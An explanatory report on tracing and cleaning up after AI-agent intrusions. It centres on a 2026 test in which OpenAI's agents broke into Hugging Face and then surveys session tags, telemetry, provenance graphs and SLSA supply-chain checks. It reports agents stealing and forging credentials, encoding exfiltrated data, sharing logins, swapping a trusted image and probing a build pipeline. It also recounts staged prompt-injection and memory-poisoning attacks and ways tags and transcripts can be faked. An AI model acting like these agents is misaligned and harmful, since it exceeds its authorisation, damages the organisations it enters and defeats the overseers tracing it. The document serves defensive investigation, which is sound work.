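According to SANS, security leaders discussing the break-in with Hugging Face asked whether the models had created their own credentials or stolen them, and Hugging Face replied that the models had stolen them.

The agents got in with existing credentials, then created new ones with a stolen signing key. OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes, and shared them with other agents. Agents then took production credentials from the systems they broke into. On 12 July, OpenAI reports, an agent downloaded a private file with a token forged from Hugging Face's signing material. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, also describes the agent taking a signing key and then making valid, short-lived tokens.

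During clean-up, responders can in principle list and replace the credentials if all of them were stolen. But if agents made tokens with a stolen key, there is no fixed list of tokens to replace, so responders have to replace the key.

Even the stolen credentials were hard to list. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually found, because the agent had encoded its data. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. Replacing only the credentials from the first search would have left most of the exposed ones in use. Hugging Face said in its July disclosure that it had replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. Precautionary replacement takes more work, but it doesn't depend on a complete list.

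### Short lifetimes, separate identities and revocation

Most published advice aims to leave fewer working credentials behind. Hugging Face lists long-lived credentials among the weaknesses the agents exploited and short-lived credentials among its priorities for defence, in a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Tailscale, which makes the software for the private network that the agents joined with a stolen key, recommends workload identity federation. With this method, a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives a temporary credential, so nobody has to store a permanent key with the program.

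Short lifetimes limit how long a forgotten or copied token works, but only if its holder can't renew it. An intruder who controls the machine may request new tokens in the program's name. A system may issue tokens that last far longer than the work requires. On 9 July, three days after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and stopped giving new workloads the shared login, agents obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Their later attempts to gain administrator rights that way failed, but the tokens could have outlasted the evaluation by many months.

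Hatagale recommends keeping signing keys in hardware or a managed service that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder may still be able to get tokens signed, but can't copy the key and keep using it after losing access. The service can also log each signature, which would give investigators the record of issuance that a forged token otherwise lacks.

Logs are more informative when each agent has its own identity. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to treat each agent as an insider with privileged but limited access, and the post-mortem it published also calls for a named human owner for each agent. If OpenAI had given each agent its own login, investigators could have traced an action on Artifactory to a particular agent's credential much more easily. They still couldn't have assumed that this agent performed the action, because the agents were sharing credentials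 on their message board.

Separate identities also limit the access that one stolen credential gives. At Hugging Face, a connector shared by several internal clusters had administrator rights because of a configuration error, so stealing its credential gave the agents control of more than one cluster. A one-hour expiry wouldn't have prevented that if the agents could use the credential within the hour. But somebody has to create, limit and eventually remove each identity, and a company may run thousands of agents for a few minutes each, so without automation the identities themselves become leftovers.

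The remaining measure is to revoke an agent's credentials when its session ends. Evidence suggests that companies often don't. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report on dormant agents that keep their credentials and access to company systems. *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026) reports that 41% of organisations say an AI agent has led to a security incident, and argues that identity controls lag behind fast-moving attacks. The 41% covers incidents of any kind, so it doesn't show how many involved a credential that should have been revoked.

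Revoking credentials when a session ends would also break some legitimate work. The developer wanted the import check to run for several days, but without a working database token it would fail that evening. A token that lasted a week would keep the check running, but anyone who copied it could use it until it expired. It would be better to give the scheduled job its own identity, with permission only to read the test data, and a new short-lived token for each run. Somebody would still have to remove that identity when the developer no longer needed the check.

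The harness can revoke only the credentials it has on record. These may include the ones it issued, but not a password the agent found in a file or an account the agent created at another service. A crash may also stop the harness before it revokes anything, so an expiry date is a useful fallback.

Replacing credentials after an incident is slower when more people and programs depend on them. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, argues that AI agents now find leaked secrets faster than teams can revoke them, and promotes automatic replacement. Automation could shorten the delay, but it would also break programs sooner if nobody had recorded that they depend on the old credentials. SANS suggests two tests. The first is to pick a service account at random and time how long it takes to find out what it has done in the last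 90 days and what it can reach. The second is to ask when the company last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper".

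## Labelling what an agent creates and linking it to a session

Tracing a leftover to an agent usually means searching logs for an event that could have produced it. The search is much shorter if the leftover, or the record of its creation, includes the ID of the session that made it. Several existing tools attach such IDs, mostly for debugging or access control, but they cover some kinds of leftover much better than others.

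### Traces and their identifiers

Companies that run agents often record the agents' activity as traces. A trace follows one request through a system and consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span records its start and end times, its own identifier, the identifier of the span that caused it and the identifier of the whole trace, so software can reassemble the spans into a tree.

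OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a common format for traces and conventions for naming their fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `gen_ai.agent.id` for the agent and `gen_ai.conversation.id` for the conversation or session. Another field, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, identifies a single tool call. The conversation field is the most useful for tracing leftovers, because a configured agent may have run thousands of sessions under the same agent ID.

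These names can still change, because OpenTelemetry gives the conventions the status "Development". According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August. The conventions call for agent and conversation identifiers only where the software has them. Recording the text of messages is optional, so a trace can follow the conventions without containing the user's request.

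*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent activity records, finds that few formats cover an agent's tool calls, memory and messages together with the changes it made to its environment. Leftovers are changes to the environment, so a detailed trace of the agent's work may include little about them.

Claude Code can send telemetry to a server the company controls, using mostly its own field names. Each event has a session identifier, and events that follow a user's prompt also share a prompt identifier. Tool events have another identifier that matches an entry in the transcript on the developer's machine. This gives responders a second copy of some of the evidence in a place an intruder on that machine may not be able to reach. By default, the copy omits the commands themselves. Even if an administrator turns on that detail, Claude Code cuts any tool argument longer than 512 characters,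 so a script of ordinary length would be incomplete. Anthropic also warns that the transcript's format changes between versions and that tools for matching the two records can break with any release.

### From one tool call to many processes

When an agent runs a project's setup script, the trace contains one tool call, with the command, its duration and perhaps its output. But the script may start dozens of programs, write hundreds of files and install a background service. In Sysdig's example, there were 64 program launches behind a single response. The operating system may have recorded every launch, but its records don't include the tool call's identifier.

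One solution is to pass the identifier to each new process. OpenTelemetry's stable specification *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* describes how to do this with environment variables, which are named values that a program normally passes to any program it starts. When an administrator has turned on Claude Code's tracing feature, which is in beta, the agent's shell commands receive a variable called `TRACEPARENT`. It contains the identifiers of the trace and of the tool call in progress. A program that reads the variable can add its own spans to the same trace.

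Most programs ignore the variable but usually still pass it on. That could help with the development server in the import example. Even if the server's listed parent no longer leads back to the agent, an administrator could normally find the trace identifier in the environment the server started with.

The hourly import check is harder to link to a session. Cron starts each job with a fresh environment, so the job doesn't inherit the variable, and the agent isn't one of its ancestors either. Any program can also copy a trace identifier and start another program with it. OpenTelemetry warns that other processes or users may be able to read environment variables if they have the right permissions.

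### Matching the two levels from outside

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that monitors an agent without support from the agent's software. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. One reads messages between the agent and the model as they pass through the encryption library, where they are readable. Another records the processes that the agent and its descendants start, the files they open and the connections they make.

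AgentSight then connects the model's replies to the system's events by combining three kinds of evidence:

- the process descends from the agent
- the event happened shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the event

Finally, a second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

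In tests on three tasks, AgentSight slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9%. The slowdown was 3.4% for understanding a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a repository. The researchers ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without it, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a slowdown of a few percent is probably acceptable on most development machines.

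Zheng and colleagues also staged an attack in which a project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model classified the activity as an attack with high confidence because the actions didn't fit the task of building the project. This is only one staged example, and they don't report how often the tool would flag harmless sessions.

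AgentSight would probably record the agent adding the import check to the cron table, but it would be unlikely to connect the check's later runs to the agent. It keeps only events from the agent's own processes and their descendants, which don't include cron's jobs.

Another approach is to build the links into the agent's tools. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV, a web standard for describing who or what produced a piece of data. Its provenance graph has separate nodes for the agent, each tool run, each model call, and each prompt and response. A developer adds one line of code to each tool, and the system then records the inputs and outputs of each run and the model calls that informed it.

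The researchers tried this on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an agent chooses settings for each printed layer and each choice affects the next. The graph let them trace a bad decision back to the prompt, the sensor data and earlier decisions. They call the evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The method suits tools with well-defined inputs and outputs better than a tool that runs any shell command, because the recorded output of such a tool may not include the files and services that the command created.

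*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further into the agent's reasons for acting. They point out that a file deletion can follow from a user's request or from poisoned text the agent read earlier, and that the system's log looks the same either way. Their graph, Agent-BOM, has one layer for lasting components such as tools, installed skills and long-term memory, and another for what happens during a run, including goals, context, decisions and actions. An auditor starts from something suspicious, traces it back to its source and forward to its effects, then checks properties such as whether anyone authorised it.

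Li and colleagues built a plugin that creates this graph in OpenClaw and tested it on four staged attacks. In one, an attacker disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its own workspace. The graph linked the deletion to the memory entry, and the entry to the outside text it came from. This could be very useful for investigating leftovers, since the session that creates a scheduled job may contain no sign of the instruction behind it.

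The tests show that the graph can represent such attacks, but not how reliably an investigator could use it to distinguish them from harmless work. The researchers chose the attacks and knew what they were looking for. They acknowledge that the graph will be incomplete if the agent's software doesn't record how it assembled the model's context or used its memory. They also acknowledge that the graph leaves out some low-level detail, so an investigator would still need the raw logs.

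*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) starts with an ordinary provenance graph of the host and adds agents, their messages and their tool requests. Such a graph could in principle include both the conversation that led to a scheduled job and the job's later runs, connected through the cron table, if someone had recorded activity at both the host and agent levels.

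### Tags on accounts, cloud sessions and objects

Responders often won't have a combined graph, but they may have simpler labels from existing systems. These labels differ in who sets them, who can change them, and whether they carry over to whatever the labelled thing creates.

| Facility | Who sets it | Does it carry over? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate service account | An administrator | Yes, to processes, files and cron jobs | An administrator |
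| Cloud session tag | Whoever requests the session | To later sessions only if marked for this | Nobody during the session |
| Kubernetes label | Whoever creates the object | Only if the object's template includes it | Anyone with permission to edit the object |
| Kubernetes owner reference | Usually Kubernetes | Each object names its direct owner | Anyone with permission to edit the object, unless an administrator restricts this |
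| Kubernetes expiry time | Whoever defines the job | Only if the job's template includes it | Anyone with permission to edit the job |
| Linux control group | The harness, container software or service manager | Yes, to child processes | Administrators and users they have authorised |
| Commit trailer | Whoever writes the commit | No | Anyone who can rewrite the commit, which changes its identifier |

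A service account is an account for a program instead of a person. If the agent has its own account on a Linux machine, its files belong to that account and its scheduled jobs sit in that account's cron table. Cron runs the jobs under the same account, so they keep this label, whereas process ancestry and `TRACEPARENT` are lost. But the label identifies only the agent, not the session, and anyone who obtains the account's credentials can act under the same name. Companies often don't give agents their own accounts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

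Cloud session tags can be more specific. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program often takes on a role, which gives it a set of permissions for a limited session. Whoever requests the session can attach tags to it, such as a task number. According to AWS, the tags are valid only for that session and appear in CloudTrail, the AWS activity log. If the program uses the role to take on another role, only tags marked as transitive carry over. A responder who follows an agent through several roles may therefore lose the task number after the first.

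AWS has a stronger label, source identity, for recording who is responsible for a session. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that the label can't be changed once set and persists for later actions in the session. Its accuracy depends on whatever set it. Neither label automatically appears on the servers or storage that the agent creates, so a responder has to find the creation event in the log and trace it back to the session.

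Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, keeps more information on the objects themselves. If the agent had set up the import check there, it would have created a schedule (a CronJob). Every hour the schedule creates a job, and the job creates a pod, which runs the program. The pod has an owner reference to the job, and the job has one to the schedule. A responder who finds a strange pod can follow these references to the schedule in seconds. The references normally end there, because no other object created the schedule. Only the Kubernetes audit log, if an administrator turned it on, would show which account created it.

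A label with the session's identifier could fill that gap, but the agent would have to put it in the right place. Kubernetes copies labels to the hourly jobs from a template inside the schedule, and to their pods from a second template inside the first. It doesn't copy a label on the schedule itself to either. An expiry setting can delete each job a fixed time after it finishes, but the schedule has no end date and keeps creating new jobs. Deleting a finished job also deletes its pods, so responders can lose the output unless the company has stored it elsewhere. Even without an expiry time, Kubernetes by default keeps only the last three successful jobs and the last failed one.

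Linux control groups, which limit how much memory and processor time a set of processes can use, can also link running processes to a session. A new process starts in its parent's group and stays there when the parent exits. If the harness ran each session in its own named group, the forgotten development server would still be in that group the next day. However, the group disappears when the machine shuts down, and a job started by cron wouldn't be in it.

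A code change can include its own label. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes how its cloud-based coding agent marks each commit, a saved set of changes to a repository. The commit lists Copilot as its author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. It also has a trailer, a line at the end of its message, with a link to the session's logs. This connects an artifact directly to a session, but only for files that the agent committed, because temporary scripts, tokens and scheduled jobs on a machine have no commit message.

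Anyone who can write a commit can add a trailer linking it to a session, so a responder should check that the session produced the commit. When detailed logging is on, Claude Code's telemetry for a session includes the identifier of each commit that the agent makes through a shell command. An intruder could copy a session's identifier into a false commit's message, but that wouldn't add the commit to the session's telemetry.

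### Identifiers that other organisations can recognise

The labels in the table work mostly within one company or platform. Hugging Face's responders could tell that their intruder was an AI agent, but they had no way to look up whose it was. Two years earlier, researchers had proposed identifiers for cases like this.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes an identifier that would show other parties whether they are dealing with an agent, and which one. The identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the organisation that runs it). In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) argues for giving each instance of a system, such as one chat session, its own identifier and making information about that instance available to those who deal with it. Responders need something close to this, because thousands of sessions can run the same model with different instructions.

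*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could connect subagents to the agent that created them, for example when an agent has divided a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. It also notes that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users, and that requiring identifiers from all software, not just agents, may be infeasible. In that case, a service that deals with both agents and ordinary programs couldn't assume that a visitor without an identifier was an intruder.

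Standards bodies have made more progress on proving which program is connecting than on proving who asked it to act. In an April 2026 review of the main standards, Otsuka and colleagues rated SPIFFE, which gives short-lived identities to running programs, as ready for use. Before issuing an identity, SPIFFE's software checks properties of the requesting program, such as its user account and container image. A different program on the same machine therefore can't get the identity just by asking for it. But SPIFFE doesn't determine what the program may do, and it can't show whether the agent is following its user's instructions or an attacker's.

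OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, handles one step of delegation, from a user to a program. An extension can list the user and the agent separately in the same token, so the service's log can show both. Delegation is harder to trace when one agent passes work to another, which passes it to a third. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let each service along the way trace the authority back to a person. They also found that the Model Context Protocol doesn't tie a tool call to the consent that justified it.

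NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity that covers authentication, authorisation, proof of who performed an action, controls against prompt injection, and governance. Otsuka and colleagues say it gives no guidance on implementing any of them. NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that month. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the initiative's request for information covered governance and security problems such as prompt injection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out the broader aim of establishing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". It recommends unique identifiers, and credentials that expire and that the agent can't transfer. If OpenAI's agents had held such credentials, they couldn't have passed working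 logins to one another on their message board.

### From a tag to the person who asked

Suppose the developer's company gives its agents a separate Linux account, collects Claude Code's telemetry with commands and prompts included, and instructs agents to write their session identifier in a comment above each cron job. A responder who finds the import check could then trace it as follows:

1. The job is in the agent account's cron table, and the comment contains a session identifier.
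2. The telemetry for that session includes a command that added the same line at 14:05. The system log shows an edit to the table by the same account at the same time.
3. The event for that command has a prompt identifier. Searching for it returns the user's prompt and every other tool call that followed from it, including those that wrote the script and requested the database token.
4. The prompt event gives the user's identity and the text, in which the developer asked the agent to "keep an eye on" the imports.
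5. The developer confirms having written the prompt.

The comment alone is weak evidence, since anyone who can edit the table can write one. The main evidence is the matching command in the telemetry, which the system log independently supports. The third step also lists other possible leftovers from the same request, so the responder does not have to find them one by one.

The last two steps can fail even if the telemetry is complete. Anthropic says Claude Code also logs prompt events for turns it starts on its own, so a prompt event doesn't prove that a person typed anything. When people use Claude in a shared channel, it works under one identity for the whole organisation, and the user fields don't show who made the request. An intruder who took over the developer's account would appear as the developer, so somebody has to ask the developer directly.

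### False, missing and outdated tags

An agent that writes its own tags may reuse an old session identifier by mistake or copy a label from another job, and an intruder with the same permissions can do either deliberately. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that a separate system assign labels at points the agent can't avoid, such as model calls, tool calls and memory writes. It would treat the agent's own explanations as artifacts that need explaining, not as testimony. HANSARD is a proposed design, but its principle also applies to existing tags. The owner of a cron table is better evidence than a comment in it, because an ordinary account can't put a job in another account's table.

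A missing tag is evidence of an intruder only if harmless jobs rarely lack one. Suppose agents have created 100 jobs on a company's machines, and an intruder has created one without a tag. If 90% of the agents' jobs have tags, 11 jobs lack them, including the intruder's. If 99% have tags, only two jobs lack them, including the intruder's. A company that doesn't know what percentage of its agents' jobs have tags can't tell how suspicious a missing tag is. That percentage can also change without anyone noticing, for example when a developer turns off telemetry that the administrator hasn't locked, or when somebody starts using a different agent.

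Checking only untagged jobs is dangerous. If the intruder had copied a tag, their job would be among the 91 or 100 tagged jobs that nobody examined. Responders can reduce this risk by comparing each tag with the session's records, as in the second step above, and software could automate much of that comparison.

An owner tag that is accurate when an agent creates a job can also become useless later. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a weekly reminder about a software integration. Six months later, the user has moved to another team and the integration no longer exists, but the job still runs with an outdated key. The tag would name somebody who probably doesn't remember the request. An expiry date would help because the job would stop even if nobody remembered it, and a user who still needed the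 job could renew it.

A correct, current tag still doesn't show that an artifact is safe. The agent may have been following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, in which case the tag correctly identifies a hijacked session. The artifact may also have changed since the agent created it. If somebody edits the import script in July, the cron job runs the new code, but its comment still refers to the June session. Even a correct tag on an unchanged artifact may only confirm what responders already know. OpenAI's staff had traced the port sweep of 27 June to the right evaluation run, and a tag on every process would have led them to the same run.

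## Checking code and packages against their recorded origin

A session tag stays in place even when somebody edits the script it describes. Software that a company builds and publishes can have a stronger record of origin, because the record includes a value computed from the file. After an incident, responders can use these records to check whether the programs on a server are still the ones the company built. This can quickly clear thousands of installed files and leave far fewer to investigate by hand, although those will usually include everything the agent wrote for its own use.

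### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short value computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, the most common method, produces a 64-character digest for a file of any size. Changing a single byte produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A responder who has the original file's digest can therefore check a copy without having the original.

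A digest doesn't show who made the file, but a digital signature can help establish that. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that somebody used the private key to sign exactly those bytes. They can't tell whether whoever signed them had stolen the key, as OpenAI's agents did on Artifactory.

An attestation is a signed claim about an artifact, such as which build system made it and from which source code. It contains the artifact's digest, so if someone attaches it to a different file, the digests won't match.

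Three open projects cover most of the work of recording and checking where software came from. in-toto defines a format for statements about that origin. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what a statement about a build should contain and how well the build system must protect it. Sigstore is a public service for signing statements and checking the signatures.

### One image from commit to check

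Suppose the developer keeps the agent's two-line fix to the import code, and the company ships the application as a container image, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The record of origin builds up as follows:

1. The fix becomes a commit. Git, the version-control software, computes the commit's identifier from its contents and from the commits before it, so any change to that history changes the identifier.
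2. A build platform, such as GitHub Actions, fetches the commit and builds the image. The image consists of layers of files and a manifest that lists each layer's digest. The manifest's own digest identifies the whole image.
3. The build produces a statement in in-toto's format. One part gives the image's name and digest. The other gives the SLSA provenance, which includes the builder, the source repository, the commit and the build's parameters.
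4. The platform issues the build an identity token that names the repository and the workflow (the file of build instructions). Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate for a new key, valid for about ten minutes. The build signs the statement with this key and discards it. A public log records the signature, so anyone can later check that it dates from those ten minutes.
5. The build uploads the image and the statement to a registry, a server that stores images, under a readable name such as `importer:1.4`.

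Three weeks later, a responder finds the image on a server after an incident. They compute its digest, find the statement with the same digest, and check the signature and the log entry. They then compare the builder, repository, workflow and commit with the ones the company expects. This comparison is necessary because anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature for their own build. If everything matches, the company's workflow built this image from that commit, and the responder can read the commit to see what the agent changed.

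in-toto can also cover work with several stages. The project's owner signs a list of the stages and of who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a stage signs a record of the files that went in and came out. A verifier then checks that each stage started with the files the previous one produced, so a file altered between testing and packaging would stand out.

A matching digest covers only the stored image. A running container can write new files on top of its image, so an agent or intruder with access to the container could add a script without changing the digest.

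### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA grades build systems by level. The table describes the build levels in version 1.2, the version the project was using in May 2026.

| Level | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Provenance exists | Somebody could have forged or altered it |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform runs the build, and consumers can authenticate the provenance | One build may affect another or reach the signing credentials |
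| Build L3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and from its signing secrets | The source code or build instructions may be malicious |

L2 already helps against impostors, because an attacker who registers a lookalike package can't produce provenance from the real project's repository (SLSA, 2026). At L3, developers rely on the platform instead of on everyone who can influence the build. On GitHub, L3 currently requires a shared workflow that individual developers don't control, so the party to trust is whoever controls that workflow.

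Version 1.2 also has a Source Track, which records how a commit came about, including whether the branch was protected, whether the change met the review requirements, and which identities took part. For the agent's two-line fix, these records could show whether the required review took place before the code went into the image.

### An image replaced under a trusted name

On 9 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's hacking test tried to get their own image run in place of a trusted one. Besides packages, Artifactory stored copies of outside images for the test machines. OpenAI reports that the agents uploaded an image to an outside account, then used a flaw in Artifactory to make it fetch that image and store it under a trusted test image's name. If OpenAI's systems had later started a target machine from that name, they could have run the agents' image automatically, giving the agents control of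 the machine they were supposed to break into.

A check of the image's name would have passed because the name was correct, but the agents had changed the server's record of which image that name pointed to.

A pinned digest would have exposed the swap. To pin an image, somebody records its digest in the configuration, and the machine requests that digest instead of a name. The machine then computes the digest of whatever it receives and rejects anything that doesn't match. Someone who controls the server can withhold the right image but can't substitute another. But the pin has to predate the swap, because pinning whatever was under that name on 10 July would have locked in the agents' image.

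OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the image. It doesn't describe the records it checked. Even if the image never ran, the altered entry was a dangerous leftover, because a routine restart could have activated it with no agent present.

In March 2026, attackers exploited a similar weakness by moving most of the version names of two build tools from the Trivy project onto malicious commits. Trent (2026) reports in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* that pipelines that referred to the tools by version name, as is common, ran the malicious code the next time they started. Researchers later estimated that the campaign exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials. Pipelines pinned to an exact earlier commit would not have picked up the change.

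Many package installers don't protect against this kind of swap either. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect malicious code that a compromised repository had inserted into legitimate packages. Fewer than half checked for tampering by default through their lockfiles, which record the versions a project depends on. Only two verified every package they downloaded. Ryan also found that although signatures are common, verifying them is uncommon. A responder therefore can't assume that a package was checked when an agent installed it, even if the project had published a digest or signature.

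### What Hugging Face checked

The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained write access to its source code, so they might have tampered with software that other people download. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that its container images and published packages were "verified clean". Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave more detail on 27 July. According to noze's summary of that timeline, the published images and packages matched the expected digests, and a review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes.

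OpenAI's account describes an event missing from those findings. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to modify a private Hugging Face repository and open a draft pull request, a proposal to merge a change. This started an automated build, during which the agents' code sent a signal over the network. OpenAI writes that the pull request was then closed and the branch deleted, and that nothing was merged, released or deployed to production.

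The two accounts appear to conflict, since a pull request normally needs a branch with at least one commit. But noze also mentions a pull request that the agent opened to probe the build pipeline, so Hugging Face knew of at least one. The review's finding may describe only what remained in the repositories afterwards, or may exclude this known probe. Neither company explains the difference.

Hugging Face checked the state of its code and published software, while OpenAI described what its agents did, including a change that no longer exists. A responder who looked only at published packages would miss the build run. The agents' code may have been able to read secrets during that run, though OpenAI reports only the network signal. Digests also can't detect theft, such as the agents' download of four private repositories, because copying a file doesn't change it.

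Finding that no unauthorised package shipped doesn't show that nobody had the access to ship one. Dubach calls such results "bounded findings" in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

### Proving integrity and finding no evidence

After the break-in, SANS suggested that security teams ask whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their artifacts, or could only say they had found no evidence of it. Hugging Face's July disclosure contains both kinds of statement. The company said it had "verified" its images and packages, but for public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted applications) it said it had found "no evidence of tampering".

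This difference is probably due to the kinds of material involved. A company publishes a package once and can record its digest then. Hugging Face users update their own models and datasets, so a changed digest is often normal. Because the agents also held some users' credentials, the agents' changes could look like the users' own work.

By 27 July Hugging Face was more definite, writing in a passage Schneier quotes that the agents had accessed five datasets connected with the tests and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. But OpenAI reports that an agent repurposed a public dataset repository on the platform to store private data. OpenAI doesn't specify whose repository it was, and whether this counts as tampering depends partly on that.

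Finding no tampering is stronger evidence that none occurred if the search was likely to detect it. Suppose responders think there is a 10% chance that somebody altered a dataset. If their search would catch half of all such changes, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would catch 95% of them, the chance falls to about 0.6%. When a company reports "no evidence" without describing its search, outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

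Comparing digests will catch almost any change, but only if the change came after somebody recorded the expected digest and the intruder couldn't edit that record. noze doesn't report where Hugging Face got its expected digests, so outsiders can't judge how much the match proves.

A mismatch is a reason to investigate a file and find out who changed it, but it doesn't prove tampering. An administrator may have patched the file, or the responder may have compared it with the wrong version. Images built for different types of processor also have different digests, even under the same name.

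### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files to npm, the main JavaScript package registry, under the name of TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages. The TanStack files carried valid attestations with the correct repository, workflow and builder.

SLSA describes how this happened. The attackers submitted a pull request, and a badly configured workflow ran its code with the project's own permissions. That code planted altered files in a cache (a store of reusable files) that the release build later used. During the release, the planted code took the build's identity token from memory and used it to publish packages and have them signed. The attackers didn't need to forge the provenance because they were inside the pipeline that normally produces it.

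Published accounts disagree about which SLSA level this defeated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports the security company StepSecurity's view that the attestations were valid at Build L3, and SANS Internet Storm Center called the attack the first documented case of its kind on npm. SLSA replies that npm's provenance reaches only L2, and that an L3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has a reputation to protect, but it wrote the L3 requirements, and a platform that lets one build alter another's cache clearly fails them. Either way, the people who installed the packages got malware, and SLSA acknowledges that the valid provenance did not protect them.

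Checking for the expected builder would not have caught the attack, because the malicious packages came from that builder. The platform's records did show that both runs that published them had failed. Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run failed, but according to SLSA, an alert on packages published from failed runs could have detected the attack within minutes.

At Hugging Face, too, agents used a pull request to get their code into an automated build. Nothing published suggests that they altered a later release. But if someone had tampered with a release build, the recorded digest would have been that of the bad package, and a later comparison would have matched. Hugging Face's digest check is therefore good evidence that nobody replaced its packages after release, but weaker evidence that the builds themselves were sound.

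Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports a case similar to TanStack's, in which ten malicious versions of another npm package were published in August, all with valid provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, describes another case in September. The signing service can also have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a vulnerability in Sigstore that let someone with a single stolen identity token keep signing permanently, which defeats the purpose of issuing certificates that last only ten minutes.

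An independent party can test a suspect build by rebuilding the same commit on separate machines that don't share the original's cache, then comparing the digests of the resulting files. This works best when builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives an identical file. Many builds aren't, often because they include the time of the build, and then a different digest proves little. Matching digests don't rule out malicious code in the source, because the rebuild would include it too.

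| Check | Image swapped under its old name | Good source, compromised build | Malicious source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Digest recorded at release | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Attestation from the expected builder | Catches it | Can miss it | Misses it |
| Independent rebuild | Catches it if the build is reproducible | Catches it if the build is reproducible | Misses it |
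| Review records for the commit | Misses it | Misses it | May catch it |

Few organisations can run all these checks on every package they depend on. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier could examine the attestations once and publish a signed summary for others to rely on. That saves work, but everyone who uses the summary depends on the verifier's judgement.

### Scripts and tools without a build record

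The agent's import script has no attestation because the agent wrote it straight to disk, without a build. Most temporary scripts, scheduled jobs and settings files lack attestations for the same reason. An intruder's scripts usually lack them too, so a missing attestation doesn't help a responder tell the two apart.

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, found two public repositories that the agent in the Hugging Face break-in had used to pass files, and catalogued 547 objects in them. It retrieved 510, including source code for dozens of separately named tools, command output, and stolen files. Build provenance could have helped identify a stolen copy of a published package, but not the tools the agent had written for itself.

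Investigators can still use digests to compare many such scripts quickly with the versions in the agent's transcripts and to find identical copies on other machines, although changing one character breaks the match.

Verified software can also serve as a foothold. The agents joined Hugging Face's private network with the Tailscale client, an ordinary program. A genuine copy would pass every digest, signature and provenance check. To find out why it was on the machine, a responder would need to know who installed it and whose key it was using.

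## When the agent could have changed the record

Finding out who installed a program depends on records, and an agent may be able to edit some of them. Claude Code's transcript, for example, is a text file on the developer's machine, and the agent can normally write wherever the developer can. An agent could damage that file by accident during a clean-up, or change it deliberately. The transcript is still useful, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent did than a record the agent couldn't edit.

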